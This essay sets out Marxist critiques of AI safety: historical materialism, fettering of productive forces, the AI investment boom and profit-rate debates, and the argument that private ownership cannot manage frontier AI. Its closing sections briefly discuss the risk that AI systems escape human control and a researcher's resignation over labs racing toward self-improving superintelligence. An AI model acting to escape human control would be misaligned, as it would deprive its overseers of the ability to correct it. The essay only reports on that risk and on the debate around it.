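# Marxist critiques of AI safety and the argument that private ownership cannot manage frontier AI

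## What do Marxists mean by a contradiction between productive forces and property relations?

Marxist critiques of AI safety are arguments by writers in the tradition of Karl Marx (1818–1883) about artificial intelligence, the companies that build it and the people who warn against it. AI safety is the research field and movement that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some Marxists treat its warnings as a symptom of class society. Others largely accept the warnings and blame the danger on private ownership, arguing that the companies that own the most advanced AI can no longer manage it.

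Writers on all sides tend to conflate three claims: that the fear of AI has a social cause, that competition for profit makes AI dangerous, and that abolishing private ownership would make it safe. None of these implies the others. A fear can have a social cause and still turn out to be correct, and a person can believe that competition makes AI dangerous while doubting that a state laboratory would be more careful.

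The argument about ownership takes a theory that Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels (1820–1895) developed for power looms and railways and applies it to AI. The theory, historical materialism, holds that how a society produces, and who controls production, largely explains its politics, law and ideas. Its central idea is that a society's productive forces can come into contradiction with its property relations.

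### The 1859 Preface

Marx never set out his theory of history at length. Readers usually start from a page or so in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), where he summarises the "guiding principle" of his studies.

Productive forces are the tools, machines, materials, knowledge and labour power that people use to produce things. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) illustrates the idea with a fisherman. The fish in the lake and his fishing pole are his means of production, his capacity to work is his labour power, and the productive forces include both.

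Property relations determine who effectively controls the productive forces. Marx uses the phrase as the legal name for what he otherwise calls relations of production, and he cares more about control than legal title. *The German Ideology*, the manuscripts he wrote with Engels in 1845–46, describes a landowner who has lost his income to competition and lacks the capital to farm. He still has legal title to the land but can do nothing with it.

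The sociologist Derek Sayer complains in *The Violence of Abstraction* (1987) that Marx leaves most of the Preface's key terms undefined or defines them in terms of one another. Later readers had to supply some of the definitions themselves, which probably helps explain why Marxists still argue about the passage.

Marx begins from relations that nobody chose. Everyone arrives in a world that already has its landlords and tenants, or its employers and wage workers, and those relations suit a certain level of productive power. Together they make up the economic structure of the society. Law and the state rise on that structure, and certain ways of thinking correspond to it. (Marxists speak of ideology where class interest or social position explains people's ideas and the ideas help to keep an order in place.)

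Property relations at first help the productive forces to grow, but at some stage the two come into conflict. Marx writes that "from forms of development of the productive forces these relations turn into their fetters", and that an era of social revolution then begins. When the economic foundation changes, the law, politics and ideas built on it sooner or later change too.

Marx's model for this contradiction was the end of feudalism. In Marx and Engels's *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848), closed guilds monopolise industry until markets outgrow what the guilds can supply. Workshops with a division of labour replace the guild masters, and steam-driven factories then replace the workshops. By then, feudal property rules obstruct the way people produce.

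Marx holds that no social order perishes until it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and that no new order arrives until its material conditions have matured inside the old one. On this theory, a Marxist who thinks capitalism is due to end has to show that it has no room left to develop the productive forces, not just that it is cruel. Marx also says that mankind sets itself only tasks it can solve, but he supports this sweeping claim with little more than an assurance that closer examination will always bear it out.

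Marxists use "contradiction" to mean a structural conflict, in which two features of one arrangement depend on each other and also work against each other. Logicians use the word differently, for a pair of statements that cannot both be true. A contradiction in the Marxist sense can last a long time, and it doesn't require anyone to behave badly, since a kind mill owner faces the same competitors as a greedy one. Marx calls capitalist production antagonistic "not in the sense of individual antagonism" but because of the social conditions in which people live.

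### Many producers, few owners

Engels gives the clearest example in *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific*, which he wrote in the late 1870s. A medieval spinner used a wheel built for one person. She generally owned both the wheel and the raw material she spun, so there was rarely any question of who owned the yarn. The factory then put hundreds or thousands of people to work on machines that only a group could operate. Production had become social, in the sense that many workers contributed to each piece of cloth and none could claim to have made it alone.

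Whoever owned the tools still owned the product, as the spinner had, although other people's labour now made it. This rule made sense while owner and worker were the same person. In the factory they were different people, but the rule remained. This is what Engels means by a contradiction between socialised production and capitalist appropriation.

Marx calls the owner's gain surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond what their wages cost. In the example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003), the goods that keep a worker alive for a day take four hours to produce, so four hours of work cover the wage, and whatever the worker produces after that goes to the employer. Marx takes this to be the source of all profit. The economics is contested; *Karl Marx* notes that one could build a formally identical theory in which corn, not labour, has the unique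 power to create a surplus. Engels's argument about the factory doesn't seem to depend on this theory, only on the observation that many people produce while a few make the decisions and collect the gains.

The arrangement also combines planning within each factory with chaos in the market, where no producer knows how much of his kind of product will be on sale or whether anyone will want it. Each manufacturer must keep improving his machinery "under penalty of ruin", so output grows faster than the markets for it, and about every ten years trade stalls. Engels counted the slump of 1877 as the sixth since 1825. He found it absurd that machines, materials and unemployed workers were all available during these crises yet stood idle. They stand idle because under capitalism the machines can run only as capital, that is, for profit.

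Owners respond by combining, according to Engels, first in joint-stock companies and then in trusts. A later edition includes the example of 48 large English alkali works that merged in 1890 into one company with a capital of £6 million. He expects state ownership to follow, beginning with the post office, the telegraphs and the railways. He sees each step as an admission that production is now society's business. But he says state ownership is "not the solution", because a state that serves the capitalist class becomes the national capitalist and its workers are still wage workers. He argues that society has to take possession of the productive forces "openly and directly".

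Yet the revolution Engels describes also starts with workers turning the means of production into state property. For him, the difference is which class controls the state, and he expects the state to die out once there is no class left to suppress. He says almost nothing about how a whole society would then agree on a plan.

### Cohen's reconstruction

For a long time, English-speaking philosophers did not regard this as a coherent theory. H. B. Acton, for example, dismissed Marxism as a "philosophical farrago". G. A. Cohen tried to change their minds in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), using the methods of analytic philosophy, and his version is still the one critics most often challenge.

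Left Voice, a socialist publication hostile to Cohen's reading, summarizes it as two theses. The development thesis is that the productive forces tend to develop throughout history. Because this is a tendency, an occasional century of stagnation would not refute it. The primacy thesis is that the level of development of a society's productive forces explains the kind of production relations it has. In a later restatement, Cohen treats the development thesis as the fundamental one.

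Marx and Engels write in the Manifesto that the bourgeoisie, the class of owners, "cannot exist without constantly revolutionising the instruments of production". This seems to mean that property relations drive technology, whereas under the primacy thesis the productive forces explain property relations. Cohen answers with functional explanation, which accounts for a thing by what it does. Birds, for example, have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Similarly, Cohen argues that societies have capitalism, when they have it, because it develops the productive forces. Once it stops developing them, it fetters them and will give way.

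Cohen uses a relative standard for fettering. *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, by Joshua Cohen, a different philosopher, quotes the formula that relations fetter the forces when "the trajectory of output levels is less high than it could be". By this standard, the property relations of an economy that grows by two per cent a year still fetter its productive forces if some feasible alternative would deliver three. If fettering instead meant that technology stopped advancing altogether, capitalism could not fetter the forces and survive, on the Manifesto's own account.

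Property relations may fetter the development of productive forces, so that better machines come late or never, or they may fetter their use, so that people use existing machines badly or not at all. Engels has both in mind and doesn't separate them. He describes fettered use when he says that factories "lie fallow" in a slump, but when he promises that socialism will bring a "constantly-accelerated development" of productive forces, he assumes that capitalism fetters development. An industry can invent quickly and still apply its inventions badly. Since AI is advancing, a Marxist who wants to extend the theory to it will mostly need the claim about use.

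That claim requires a definition of good use. G. A. Cohen suggested that gross national product might be the wrong measure and that the standard of living, in some richer sense, might be the right one. Joshua Cohen replies by asking whether more work for more pay is an improvement, and whether a society does better if average advantage rises while the gap between people widens, or if the worst-off gain while the best-off lose. If the test is only that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, a great many arrangements pass and the theory explains little. If the test is the greatest total advantage, it is hard to believe that history selects for it, and not obviously good news if it does.

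Under the relative standard, anyone who claims that private ownership fetters a technology must also say which property relations would be better, by what measure, and when they would be feasible. Evidence of waste under the present owners is only half of the comparison.

### Does history bear the theory out?

The social theorist Jon Elster challenged Cohen's use of functional explanation. Biologists can explain why birds with useful bones became common, since natural selection weeded out the rest. Elster objected that Cohen had no comparable mechanism to explain why property relations that hold technology back would disappear, since nobody directs history with the aim of increasing productive power. The French philosopher Simone Weil had raised a similar worry earlier. She thought Marx had credited matter with "an unceasing aspiration towards the best", which is a property of minds.

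Cohen reasonably replied that enough evidence of a pattern can justify an explanation before anyone knows the mechanism. An atheist before Darwin could have seen how well animals fit their surroundings and concluded that birds have hollow bones for flight, without knowing how this came about. Marxists who try to supply the mechanism naturally turn to a version of Darwin's, in which people try out new economic arrangements and those that raise productive power spread. But such a process depends heavily on accident, which makes it hard to predict communism, as Marx wanted to do.

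Another objection is that the evidence is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "patchy at best". Societies have stagnated or gone backwards for long periods without a revolution to remove the arrangements responsible. A ruling class may care more about keeping its power than about output, and a society may put its religion or customs first. Marx and Engels themselves write that earlier industrial classes had to preserve the old methods of production in order to exist, and that only the bourgeoisie has to keep overturning them. If so, steady technical progress may be peculiar to capitalism rather than a general tendency of human history. Property relations would then decide whether technology advances, which is close to the opposite of the primacy thesis. A defender can answer that productive power has still risen over thousands of years. This is true, but it does little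 to explain when any particular order falls.

Marxists disagree about how much of this to attribute to Marx. Left Voice accuses Cohen of technological determinism and groups him with Karl Kautsky and Georgii Plekhanov, leading socialist theorists in the decades before the First World War. Jacobin denies that Marx's theory, as Cohen presents it, is deterministic in any sense that rules out free will. In *The German Ideology*, Marx writes that productive forces shape the forms of social life and are shaped by them in turn.

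Marxists have more than once concluded too early that capitalism was holding back the productive forces. Engels thought in the 1870s that class rule had already become a hindrance to development. The socialist writer Michael Pröbsting, in *AI, Marxism & productive forces*, published by Links, concedes in a note that Marx and Engels judged capitalism exhausted too soon, and credits the point to Leon Trotsky. Yet Pröbsting also quotes Trotsky writing in 1938 of the "stagnation of the productive forces", only a few years before the great boom that followed the Second World War.

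These criticisms mainly weaken the prediction. People can still ask, without expecting a revolution, whether the present owners of a particular technology put it to worse use than a feasible alternative would, and they can examine this case by case.

### From fetters to destructive forces

Marx and Engels describe property relations as fetters that hold productive forces back, but they also describe productive forces that do harm, which is a different complaint. Marx writes in *The German Ideology* that under private property the forces of big industry received "a one-sided development only", became "for the majority destructive forces", and in many cases found no use at all. In another passage from the same manuscripts, which Pröbsting quotes, Marx and Engels write that under existing relations some forces "only cause mischief", and they give machinery and money as examples.

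The best-known image of this contradiction is in the Manifesto, where Marx and Engels compare bourgeois society to a sorcerer "no longer able to control the powers of the nether world" that he has called up. The lines that follow are about commercial crises, not runaway machines. The economy as a whole has slipped out of control, with goods piling up unsold and owners destroying productive capacity because society has too much of it. The same passage describes the productive forces as both too powerful for bourgeois property and fettered by it.

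Engels returned to the image, arguing that social forces work blindly and destructively for as long as people fail to understand them. Once producers understand these forces and work together, they can turn them from "master demons into willing servants", as engineers put the electricity of a lightning storm to work in the telegraph. He assumes, reasonably for looms and telegraphs, that people can control a productive force once they understand it and own it in common.

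The two complaints imply different remedies. If property relations hold technology back, ending them should let it grow faster, as Engels expected. But if they have made technology develop in harmful ways, no one should want the same technology to grow faster.

In a passage from *Marx in the Anthropocene* (2022) that Pröbsting reproduces, the Japanese Marxist scholar Kohei Saito criticises the traditional view for fetishising the productive forces developed under capitalism, "as if they were neutral forces" that workers could take over and use for socialism. He objects that this view ignores how capitalist relations have transformed the labour process itself. Joseph Stalin's 1938 essay on historical materialism is a good example of the view Saito criticises. For Stalin, property relations can speed up or slow down the development of the productive forces but do not determine what kind of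 forces they are.

Pröbsting's own examples are that states pay for weapons and surveillance, that industry makes ever-faster smartphones while people die of curable diseases, and that nobody makes long-lasting light bulbs because they would earn less. He also quotes Fred Magdoff and John Bellamy Foster, who argue that capitalism favours technologies that increase profit and throughput, including fossil fuels and toxic synthetic chemicals. He asserts some of this without support, such as the claim that oil companies suppressed alternatives to the petrol car for decades. He also gives little argument for counting AI as another productive force turned destructive.

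Still, whoever pays for a machine influences what it is for, though how much depends on the machine. A telegraph line carries a union's messages as readily as a bank's. But a machine built to set the pace for its operators would have to be redesigned before it could serve them. If Saito is right about a given technology, a change of owner will not be enough, and the new owners would have to rebuild it or give it up.

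Saito also argues that Marx moved away from the outlook of 1859. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saito holds that Marx came to favour ecologically sustainable growth after the first volume of *Capital*, and communism without growth in his last years. Other Marxists accept only part of Saito's argument. Pröbsting welcomes the attack on neutrality but rejects Saito's politics, and still holds that the productive forces are primary "in the last instance".

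### Some terms from AI safety

The other vocabulary in this dispute comes from the people the Marxists are criticising. AI safety differs from ordinary concern about faulty products because it addresses the possibility that humans will lose control of advanced AI systems altogether.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. This is narrower than making AI good for everyone, since an aligned system will pursue bad goals if those people have them.

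Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. A few companies build these models.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In Marx's terms, a means of production would take over the work of improving the means of production, work that has so far required human labour power.

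## How is frontier AI supposed to expose this contradiction?

Marxists who apply the theory to frontier AI tend to agree that the technology has outgrown private ownership, but they mean at least four different things by this. Some expect AI to set off an economic crisis. Some object that a few companies own what much of humanity helped to make. Others complain that profit directs a useful technology to poor ends, and still others that private ownership makes the technology itself dangerous.

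These claims need different evidence. A stock market crash would support the claim about crisis, but it wouldn't be evidence for or against AI being dangerous. A company might use a model very well even if it had no right to the books it trained the model on.

### A crisis whether AI fails or succeeds

Nick Beams argues in *AI development and the contradictions of capitalism* (February 2026), published by the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site (WSWS), that AI could bring the greatest advance of the productive forces in history. He also argues that it threatens capitalism with crisis both if it fails as an investment and if it succeeds.

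If it fails, companies will have spent trillions of dollars on data centres that never earn back their cost. Beams also worries about what Marxists call moral depreciation, when a machine loses value because a better one has come out rather than because it has worn out. At the start of 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a chatbot that, in his account, matched the existing ones at a fraction of the cost and on weaker chips. If that keeps happening, today's data centres become stranded assets, while the debts taken on to build them remain.

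If AI succeeds, it ruins other companies. After Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which automates some coding, customer support and legal work, a JPMorgan index of software shares fell 7 per cent. Software companies have borrowed heavily from private credit funds, which lend directly to businesses. Beams cites a worst case from the bank UBS in which the default rate on such loans in the United States rises to 13 per cent. UBS thinks AI could disrupt up to 35 per cent of this $1.7 trillion market, or about $600 billion of loans.

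Beams predicts a crisis whether AI fails or succeeds, so it is hard to see what would count against his argument. The obvious candidate is an outcome in between, where AI earns an ordinary return and lenders absorb their losses on the companies it replaces. Beams doesn't consider this, though one of his own examples suggests it. BlackBerry phones were everywhere and then disappeared within a few years, but the phone industry did very well.

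The two halves of the argument also work against each other. Customers who drop their software supplier for AI have to pay somebody for the AI, which makes the data centres a better investment. Both halves could come true if competition pushed the price of AI so low that software companies went bankrupt and the people who built the AI never got their money back. The DeepSeek and Claude Cowork examples would then have to happen at the same time. Beams doesn't make this connection, which would have improved his case.

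Even then the result would be a financial crisis, and capitalism has survived many of those. Beams expects class struggle to erupt afterward and says that AI has demolished the old objection that nobody can plan an economy, but he gives little argument for either claim.

### Is the boom a bubble?

Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to Chittum's Fortune article *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total for these two companies, Google and Meta at between $720 billion and $740 billion. The four companies spent 84 per cent more in the third quarter than a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) also includes Oracle, and reports that the five companies together spent $31.8 billion more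 in a quarter than their operations brought in. Of the five, only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash.

In *Silicon mountain*, the Marxist economist Michael Roberts (2025) was already sure that the bubble would burst. In *Just one big trade*, Roberts (2026) explains part of the reason with an example of circular financing. Microsoft buys $100 billion of hardware from Nvidia and other suppliers, who record it as revenue. The suppliers invest the money in OpenAI, which spends it renting Microsoft's data centres, so Microsoft has revenue too. All the companies' accounts look healthy, although nobody outside the circle has bought anything.

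Roberts also calculates that the big data-centre companies would need $2–5 trillion of revenue a year on top of their current $1.5 trillion to earn a 10 per cent return. The range is wide, and the result depends heavily on the profit margin he assumes, which he doesn't give. But he is surely right that the outcome matters a great deal. He reports that technology investment accounted for 93 per cent of American growth in the year to March 2026.

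Scott Timcke goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*. He argues that the boom is a symptom of a shortage of profitable outlets, and that capital has poured into AI for lack of better options. He points to heavy losses, speculative valuations and fragile revenue. However, his evidence on the companies' finances covers 2022 to 2025, and he himself puts Anthropic's recurring revenue at $47 billion a year by the middle of 2026, so revenue may no longer be fragile.

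But there are signs of real demand. Revenue at Google's cloud division more than doubled in the third quarter, and revenue at Microsoft's grew by 48 per cent. Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut the AI budget. Circular financing makes the cloud figures weaker evidence than they seem, since AI companies are among the customers. The survey is better evidence on this point, but it measured only plans, which can change. According to an essay in New Left Review, AI companies attracted customers with free access and flat rates, then began charging by use, and their customers' finance departments began to take notice.

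Investors became nervous in the autumn. Alphabet, Google's owner, lost almost 13 per cent of its market value in one day in late October. On 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4 per cent, its worst day since April 2025. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) mentions borrowing costs, talk of a bubble, and Democratic election victories that made government pauses on data-centre construction more likely. On 20 November the S&P 500 fell another 3.7 per cent, and the Nasdaq, which contains more technology companies, fell 5.3 per cent. Most shares outside technology rose that day, according to CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026).

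At its lowest, the S&P 500 was more than 11 per cent below its October record. By 1 December it had recovered about half of that loss, as AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) reports, although Nvidia's shares were still down about a third. The index was up about 8 per cent for the year. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) lists circular financing among the causes of the November fall, along with the elections and a leadership crisis at Nvidia.

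This was not the collapse that Roberts predicts, and at least one of its causes was unrelated to whether AI is profitable. But it doesn't refute him either. In a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a spending cut within six months.

Roberts concedes, however, that AI may eventually raise profits and productivity, but only after a crash, as happened with the railways and the internet. Such a crash would be a wasteful and cruel way to develop a technology, but the railways were still built.

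### Does automation lower the rate of profit?

Behind the talk of bubbles there is an older argument, that capitalists undermine their own profits by replacing workers with machines. Marx gives it in *Capital Vol. III*, which Engels published from his manuscripts in 1894. Call spending on machines and materials c, wages v, and surplus value s. The rate of profit is then

s / (c + v)

Marx holds that only labour creates new value, and that machines pass on the value that went into making them. If a capitalist shifts spending from wages to machines, total capital stays the same but there is less labour to draw a surplus from. This tends to lower the rate of profit, which is the surplus divided by total capital. The first two rows of the table show the effect, and the other two show why Marxists dispute it.

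| | c | v | s | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Machines replace workers | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Remaining workers yield more surplus | 80 | 20 | 40 | 40% |
| Machines also become cheaper | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% |

In the first two rows workers produce as much surplus as they receive in wages, yet the rate of profit drops from 50 to 20 per cent. (The second row is Marx's own example.) But employers who install machines usually also try to get more out of each worker, and if s rises to 40, the rate recovers to 40 per cent. The industries that make machines also improve, and if the same machines now cost 40, the rate is 67 per cent, higher than at the start.

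In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, Marx lists the forces that work against his law of the falling rate of profit, including more intense exploitation, cheaper machines and foreign trade. He concludes that the law "acts only as a tendency", but he thought the rate would fall in the end.

He has a decent argument. Workers add v + s of new value, so even if they worked for nothing, the owner could not get more than that. The rate of profit therefore cannot exceed (v + s)/c. In the second row the ceiling is 40/80, or 50 per cent, and if c keeps growing relative to labour, the ceiling must keep falling. But c is the value of the machines, not their number. In the last row, where the machines are cheap, the ceiling is 60/40, or 150 per cent. Whether the number of machines grows faster than the value of each one falls is an empirical question.

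Timcke thinks AI looks like the second row. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost several million dollars, and for GPT-4 it cost perhaps $50–100 million, while wages are a small part of the total. He calls this an inference because the leading AI companies had not published audited accounts. But the equipment is also getting cheaper, which complicates Beams's argument. Beams treats the falling value of existing data centres as a threat to the system, whereas Marx lists the depreciation of existing capital among the things that hold the rate of profit up, since companies that buy chips later benefit from the lower prices even though earlier buyers lose money.

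The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio raised a deeper problem in 1961. He assumed that wages buy a fixed quantity of goods, and that capitalists adopt a new technique only if it lowers their costs at current prices. From these assumptions he proved that once competitors have copied the technique and prices have settled, the general rate of profit cannot be lower than before.

We can see why in an economy that produces only corn. Suppose each tonne of harvest takes 0.4 tonnes of seed and 0.4 tonnes in wages. The farmer puts in 0.8 tonnes and gets back 1, a profit of 25 per cent. A new method takes 0.6 tonnes of seed but needs so much less labour that the wage bill falls to 0.1 tonnes. The farmer now puts in 0.7 tonnes and gets back 1, a profit of 43 per cent, even though seed has replaced labour just as Marx described. No farmer would choose a method that took more than 0.8 tonnes in total,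 because it would lower the rate of profit.

Defenders of Marx reply that the assumptions are wrong. For example, profits can fall if real wages rise. But this would be a different theory, and Marx himself called it absurd to blame falling profits on rising wages, except in unusual cases. A better reply, made by the economist Andrew Kliman, is that Okishio values last year's machines at this year's prices. A company has to recover what it actually paid, so its return on past spending can fall when machines quickly become cheaper. This fits AI chips quite well. It is less clear that such losses add up to a permanent decline, because the company eventually writes off the old chips and buys cheaper ones. Marxists still disagree about the law, and Reading Capital's *Chapter 13*, an online commentary, names the Marx scholar Michael Heinrich among those who reject it.

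The other objection is to the premise that only labour adds value. Most economists reject this premise, partly because they can calculate profit rates without it. The profit rates in the corn economy came from quantities of seed, wages and harvest, without counting hours of labour. The economist Piero Sraffa showed how to do the same for an economy with many goods.

If the corn economy were fully automated and needed only 0.6 tonnes of seed and no workers to grow 1 tonne, the owner would still make a profit of 67 per cent. On Marx's theory there would be no surplus value and therefore no profit. A Marxist can fairly answer that an economy with no wage workers is no longer capitalist, since value is a relation between people who exchange the products of labour, but the owner would still have the extra corn.

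John Case (2026) is one of the few Marxists to address this problem directly for AI, in *AI's potential to change society*, which he wrote for the Communist Party USA's website but not on the party's behalf. He wonders whether intelligent machines could make a creative contribution to production that, under the labour theory, only humans can make. He also admits that Marx never properly defined the "socially necessary labor time" on which the theory rests. He tries to resolve the problem by arguing that AI will drive the cost of many goods towards zero, and that nobody can profit from what is abundant. This conclusion seems hasty. A trained model is cheap to copy, but running it takes chips and electricity, and suppliers were short of capacity in October 2026. An owner can also keep the price of an abundant good high by controlling who gets it.

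Roberts (2026), in *Global profits*, finds that the rate of profit in the productive part of the American economy fell sharply through the 2010s and has risen since 2020. He attributes the rise to workers receiving a smaller share of national income. This is the third row of the table, and the finding comes from an economist who generally defends Marx on this point. The recovery is also awkward for Timcke, whose argument starts from declining profitability. Timcke could answer that the recovery is partly the AI boom, since one estimate cited by Roberts attributes around 80 per cent of the recent increase in profits outside finance to Nvidia and its biggest customers. If so, no one will know how durable the recovery is until the boom is over.

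### The general intellect in private hands

The complaint about appropriation doesn't depend on any of this. It usually starts from the *Grundrisse*, notebooks Marx wrote in 1857–58 that were published in full in English in 1973. In a few pages on machinery, he imagines an industry so reliant on science that labour becomes a minor part of production, necessary but subordinate. Machines then show how far "general social knowledge has become a direct force of production" and how far the "general intellect" governs social life.

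The general intellect is, roughly, all the knowledge a society puts to work in production. Marx thinks it creates a problem for capital, which still measures wealth by labour time when labour is no longer the main source of wealth. Capital thus "works towards its own dissolution", he writes. This differs from the argument about falling profits because labour time stops making sense as a measure at all, and some readers take Marx to be abandoning the labour theory of value for advanced economies.

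People now read these pages as a description of large language models. Michael Peters, in PESA Agora's *AIMarx as Neo-Autonomist Research Programme* (2025), calls AI the "embodied general intellect", which big technology companies own and charge rent for. He draws on Italian Autonomism, a Marxist current that made these pages famous. But *Marx against Marx*, a critical study of the passage, warns that enthusiasts tend to rely on suggestive phrases rather than Marx's argument, and notes that "general intellect" appears only once. Marx was writing about automatic machinery in factories, so the argument about AI needs its own support.

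Case's version of the argument starts from what Lenin called the socialisation of labour. Over a million workers in more than forty countries help make the iPhone. The labour behind AI models also includes the work of the people whose writing, pictures and code the companies train them on, most of whom never agreed to it and received nothing. As in Engels's factory, many people make the product together, but here there are far more of them.

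The complaint is strongest for recent work by people who still make a living from it, because an AI company may copy their books to make something that competes with them. It is weaker for the accumulated knowledge of humanity, which nobody in particular could claim payment for. Every product draws on that knowledge, and a bridge builder who uses Newton's mechanics owes nothing to Newton's heirs.

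It is unclear whether any of this amounts to a contradiction in Marx's sense. Case notes that AI companies have to trample on intellectual property "as currently defined" to get their data. Copyright is a property relation, and here it fetters the productive forces, but the capitalists removing that obstacle are themselves private owners, richer than the ones whose claims they override.

A stronger argument is that private ownership restricts the use of AI once it exists. Serving one more user costs little compared with training the model, and a price well above the cost of running it excludes people who could have benefited. Companies also keep their methods secret, so they pay to discover the same things twice. But somebody has to pay for the training, and companies do so because they expect to charge for the model. A public fund could pay instead, as governments do for much basic science,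 though a comparison with private ownership would then have to include what the fund would have failed to build.

The complaint also does not, by itself, justify common ownership. If the wrong is that contributors got nothing, other possible remedies include paying them, taxing the companies, or giving the public a share of the profits.

### Profitable uses and good uses

On misuse, Peters says that capitalist imperatives such as surveillance and prediction for profit, "not social need", drive the development of AI. Roberts argues that companies can profit from AI only by cutting jobs and blocking attempts to regulate it.

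Much of this argument does not depend on Marxism. A company that seeks profit builds what people with money will pay for, so a better way to target advertisements may attract more investment than a drug for a disease that mainly affects poor people. The company also has little reason to consider externalities, which are the costs its decisions impose on others. A clear example is a neighbour who pays more for electricity so that a company can train a model. According to AP, American voters of both parties object to what data centres have done to their electricity bills.

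A list of bad uses isn't enough to show the contradiction. Case's main example of what AI can do is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its makers a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It came from Google DeepMind, which belongs to one of the largest companies in the world. Case thinks Google let the laboratory spend more or less without limit. Perhaps this was an exception that a very profitable company could afford, and a public laboratory could have done the same. In that case, the fault lies in how the company chooses its projects, not in private ownership as such.

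Roberts cites figures for investment across the American economy. Over three years, investment in computing equipment grew by 11 per cent a year and investment in software by 8 per cent, while all other investment combined shrank by 1.6 per cent a year. He implies that AI is taking investment away from the rest of the economy. It may be, but other investment might have fallen anyway, for instance because borrowing became expensive. To show that the money was misused, he would have to say which of the forgone investments were worth more than the data centres, and by what standard.

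Marxist critics would also have to show that other owners would choose better. States buy weapons and surveillance systems without any profit motive of their own. The claim is still plausible in individual cases, though a tax or regulation can sometimes fix the problem without changing ownership.

### Too slow or too fast?

The claim that capitalism is fettering AI faces a difficulty, because AI is not stagnating. The companies nearly doubled their investment in a year, to more than $700 billion, and even Timcke, who thinks the boom is a symptom of decline, considers the technology indisputably impressive.

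Under Cohen's relative standard, fast growth is no defence if a feasible alternative would be faster. An economy in which laboratories pooled their results and stopped duplicating each other's work might be faster, but it would also have to raise comparable sums of money and choose good projects without the pressure of competition. None of these writers shows that a socialist economy would do this. It also isn't clear that they should want to show it, because most people who warn about AI think it is already developing too fast.

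This weakens the claim about crisis most. Beams has to show more than that AI will cause a slump, because the theory he appeals to requires private ownership to have become a lasting obstacle. If Roberts is right that AI may deliver benefits after a crash, the crash is only an interruption. The complaint about appropriation is hardly affected, because it is mainly about fairness, and appropriation can be unfair however fast technology develops. But it gives little reason to expect capitalism to end. The complaint about misuse survives as a claim about fettered use, provided its defenders say what a better use would be and who would bring it about.

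The remaining claim is that AI in private hands becomes one of Marx's destructive forces. Peters mentions it only in passing, when he asks whether artificial life might create forces in financial markets or logistics that nobody could control. AI safety researchers have a much more developed version, in which companies build systems they cannot control and competition discourages them from stopping. A Marxist can accept this and blame the property relations. But it reverses the complaint that owners are too timid in developing the productive forces. Here they are too reckless, and the remedy of restraining the technology is itself a fetter.

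One way to reconcile the two is to account for risk when measuring output. Suppose private competition would double what a society produces but carry a one-in-five chance of destroying it, while a more cautious arrangement would safely raise production by 70 per cent. Expected output would be 1.6 times the present level under competition (0.8 × 2) and 1.7 times under the cautious arrangement. In this sense, private ownership would hold society back by going too fast.

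This argument is coherent and may be true, but its conclusion depends on the one-in-five chance of disaster. If the chance were one in ten, competition would come out ahead, at 1.8. We can't work out the right number from Marx's theory, which is about classes and production, because the number depends largely on how AI systems behave. A Marxist who wants to make this argument has to get it from somewhere else, most likely from the AI safety researchers whose fears other Marxists dismiss as ideology.

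## Why do Marxist writers read fears about AI as a symptom of class relations?

Marxists who read the fear of AI as a symptom of class relations are calling it ideology, meaning a belief that comes from people's social position and helps preserve the existing order. Marx's response to the economist Nassau Senior is an example of this kind of explanation. In 1837 Senior argued that a factory's whole net profit came from the last hour of the working day, so a law that shortened the day by an hour would wipe it out. Marx pointed out in *Capital* how well this suited the manufacturers, who were fighting such a law. Their interest explained why they liked the theory, but to refute it Marx went through Senior's arithmetic to show that it was wrong.

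Critics explain fears about AI in at least three ways. Some say companies and governments use the alarm as a pretext, some say people blame the machine for what its owners do, and some say talk of doom sells the product. These explanations don't fit together very well, because someone who thinks the alarm is a pretext can also think it is fully justified, while someone who calls it advertising usually thinks it is exaggerated.

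### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on most of its data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He added that people who build AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

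Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He thought present models posed little risk, but he worried about what recursive self-improvement might produce. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said developers carry on partly because of "commercial incentives" and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals.

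Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He feared that Anthropic would compromise safety to beat its competitors, but told Axios that he had not seen it do so, as Mills reports in *Scoop* (2026).

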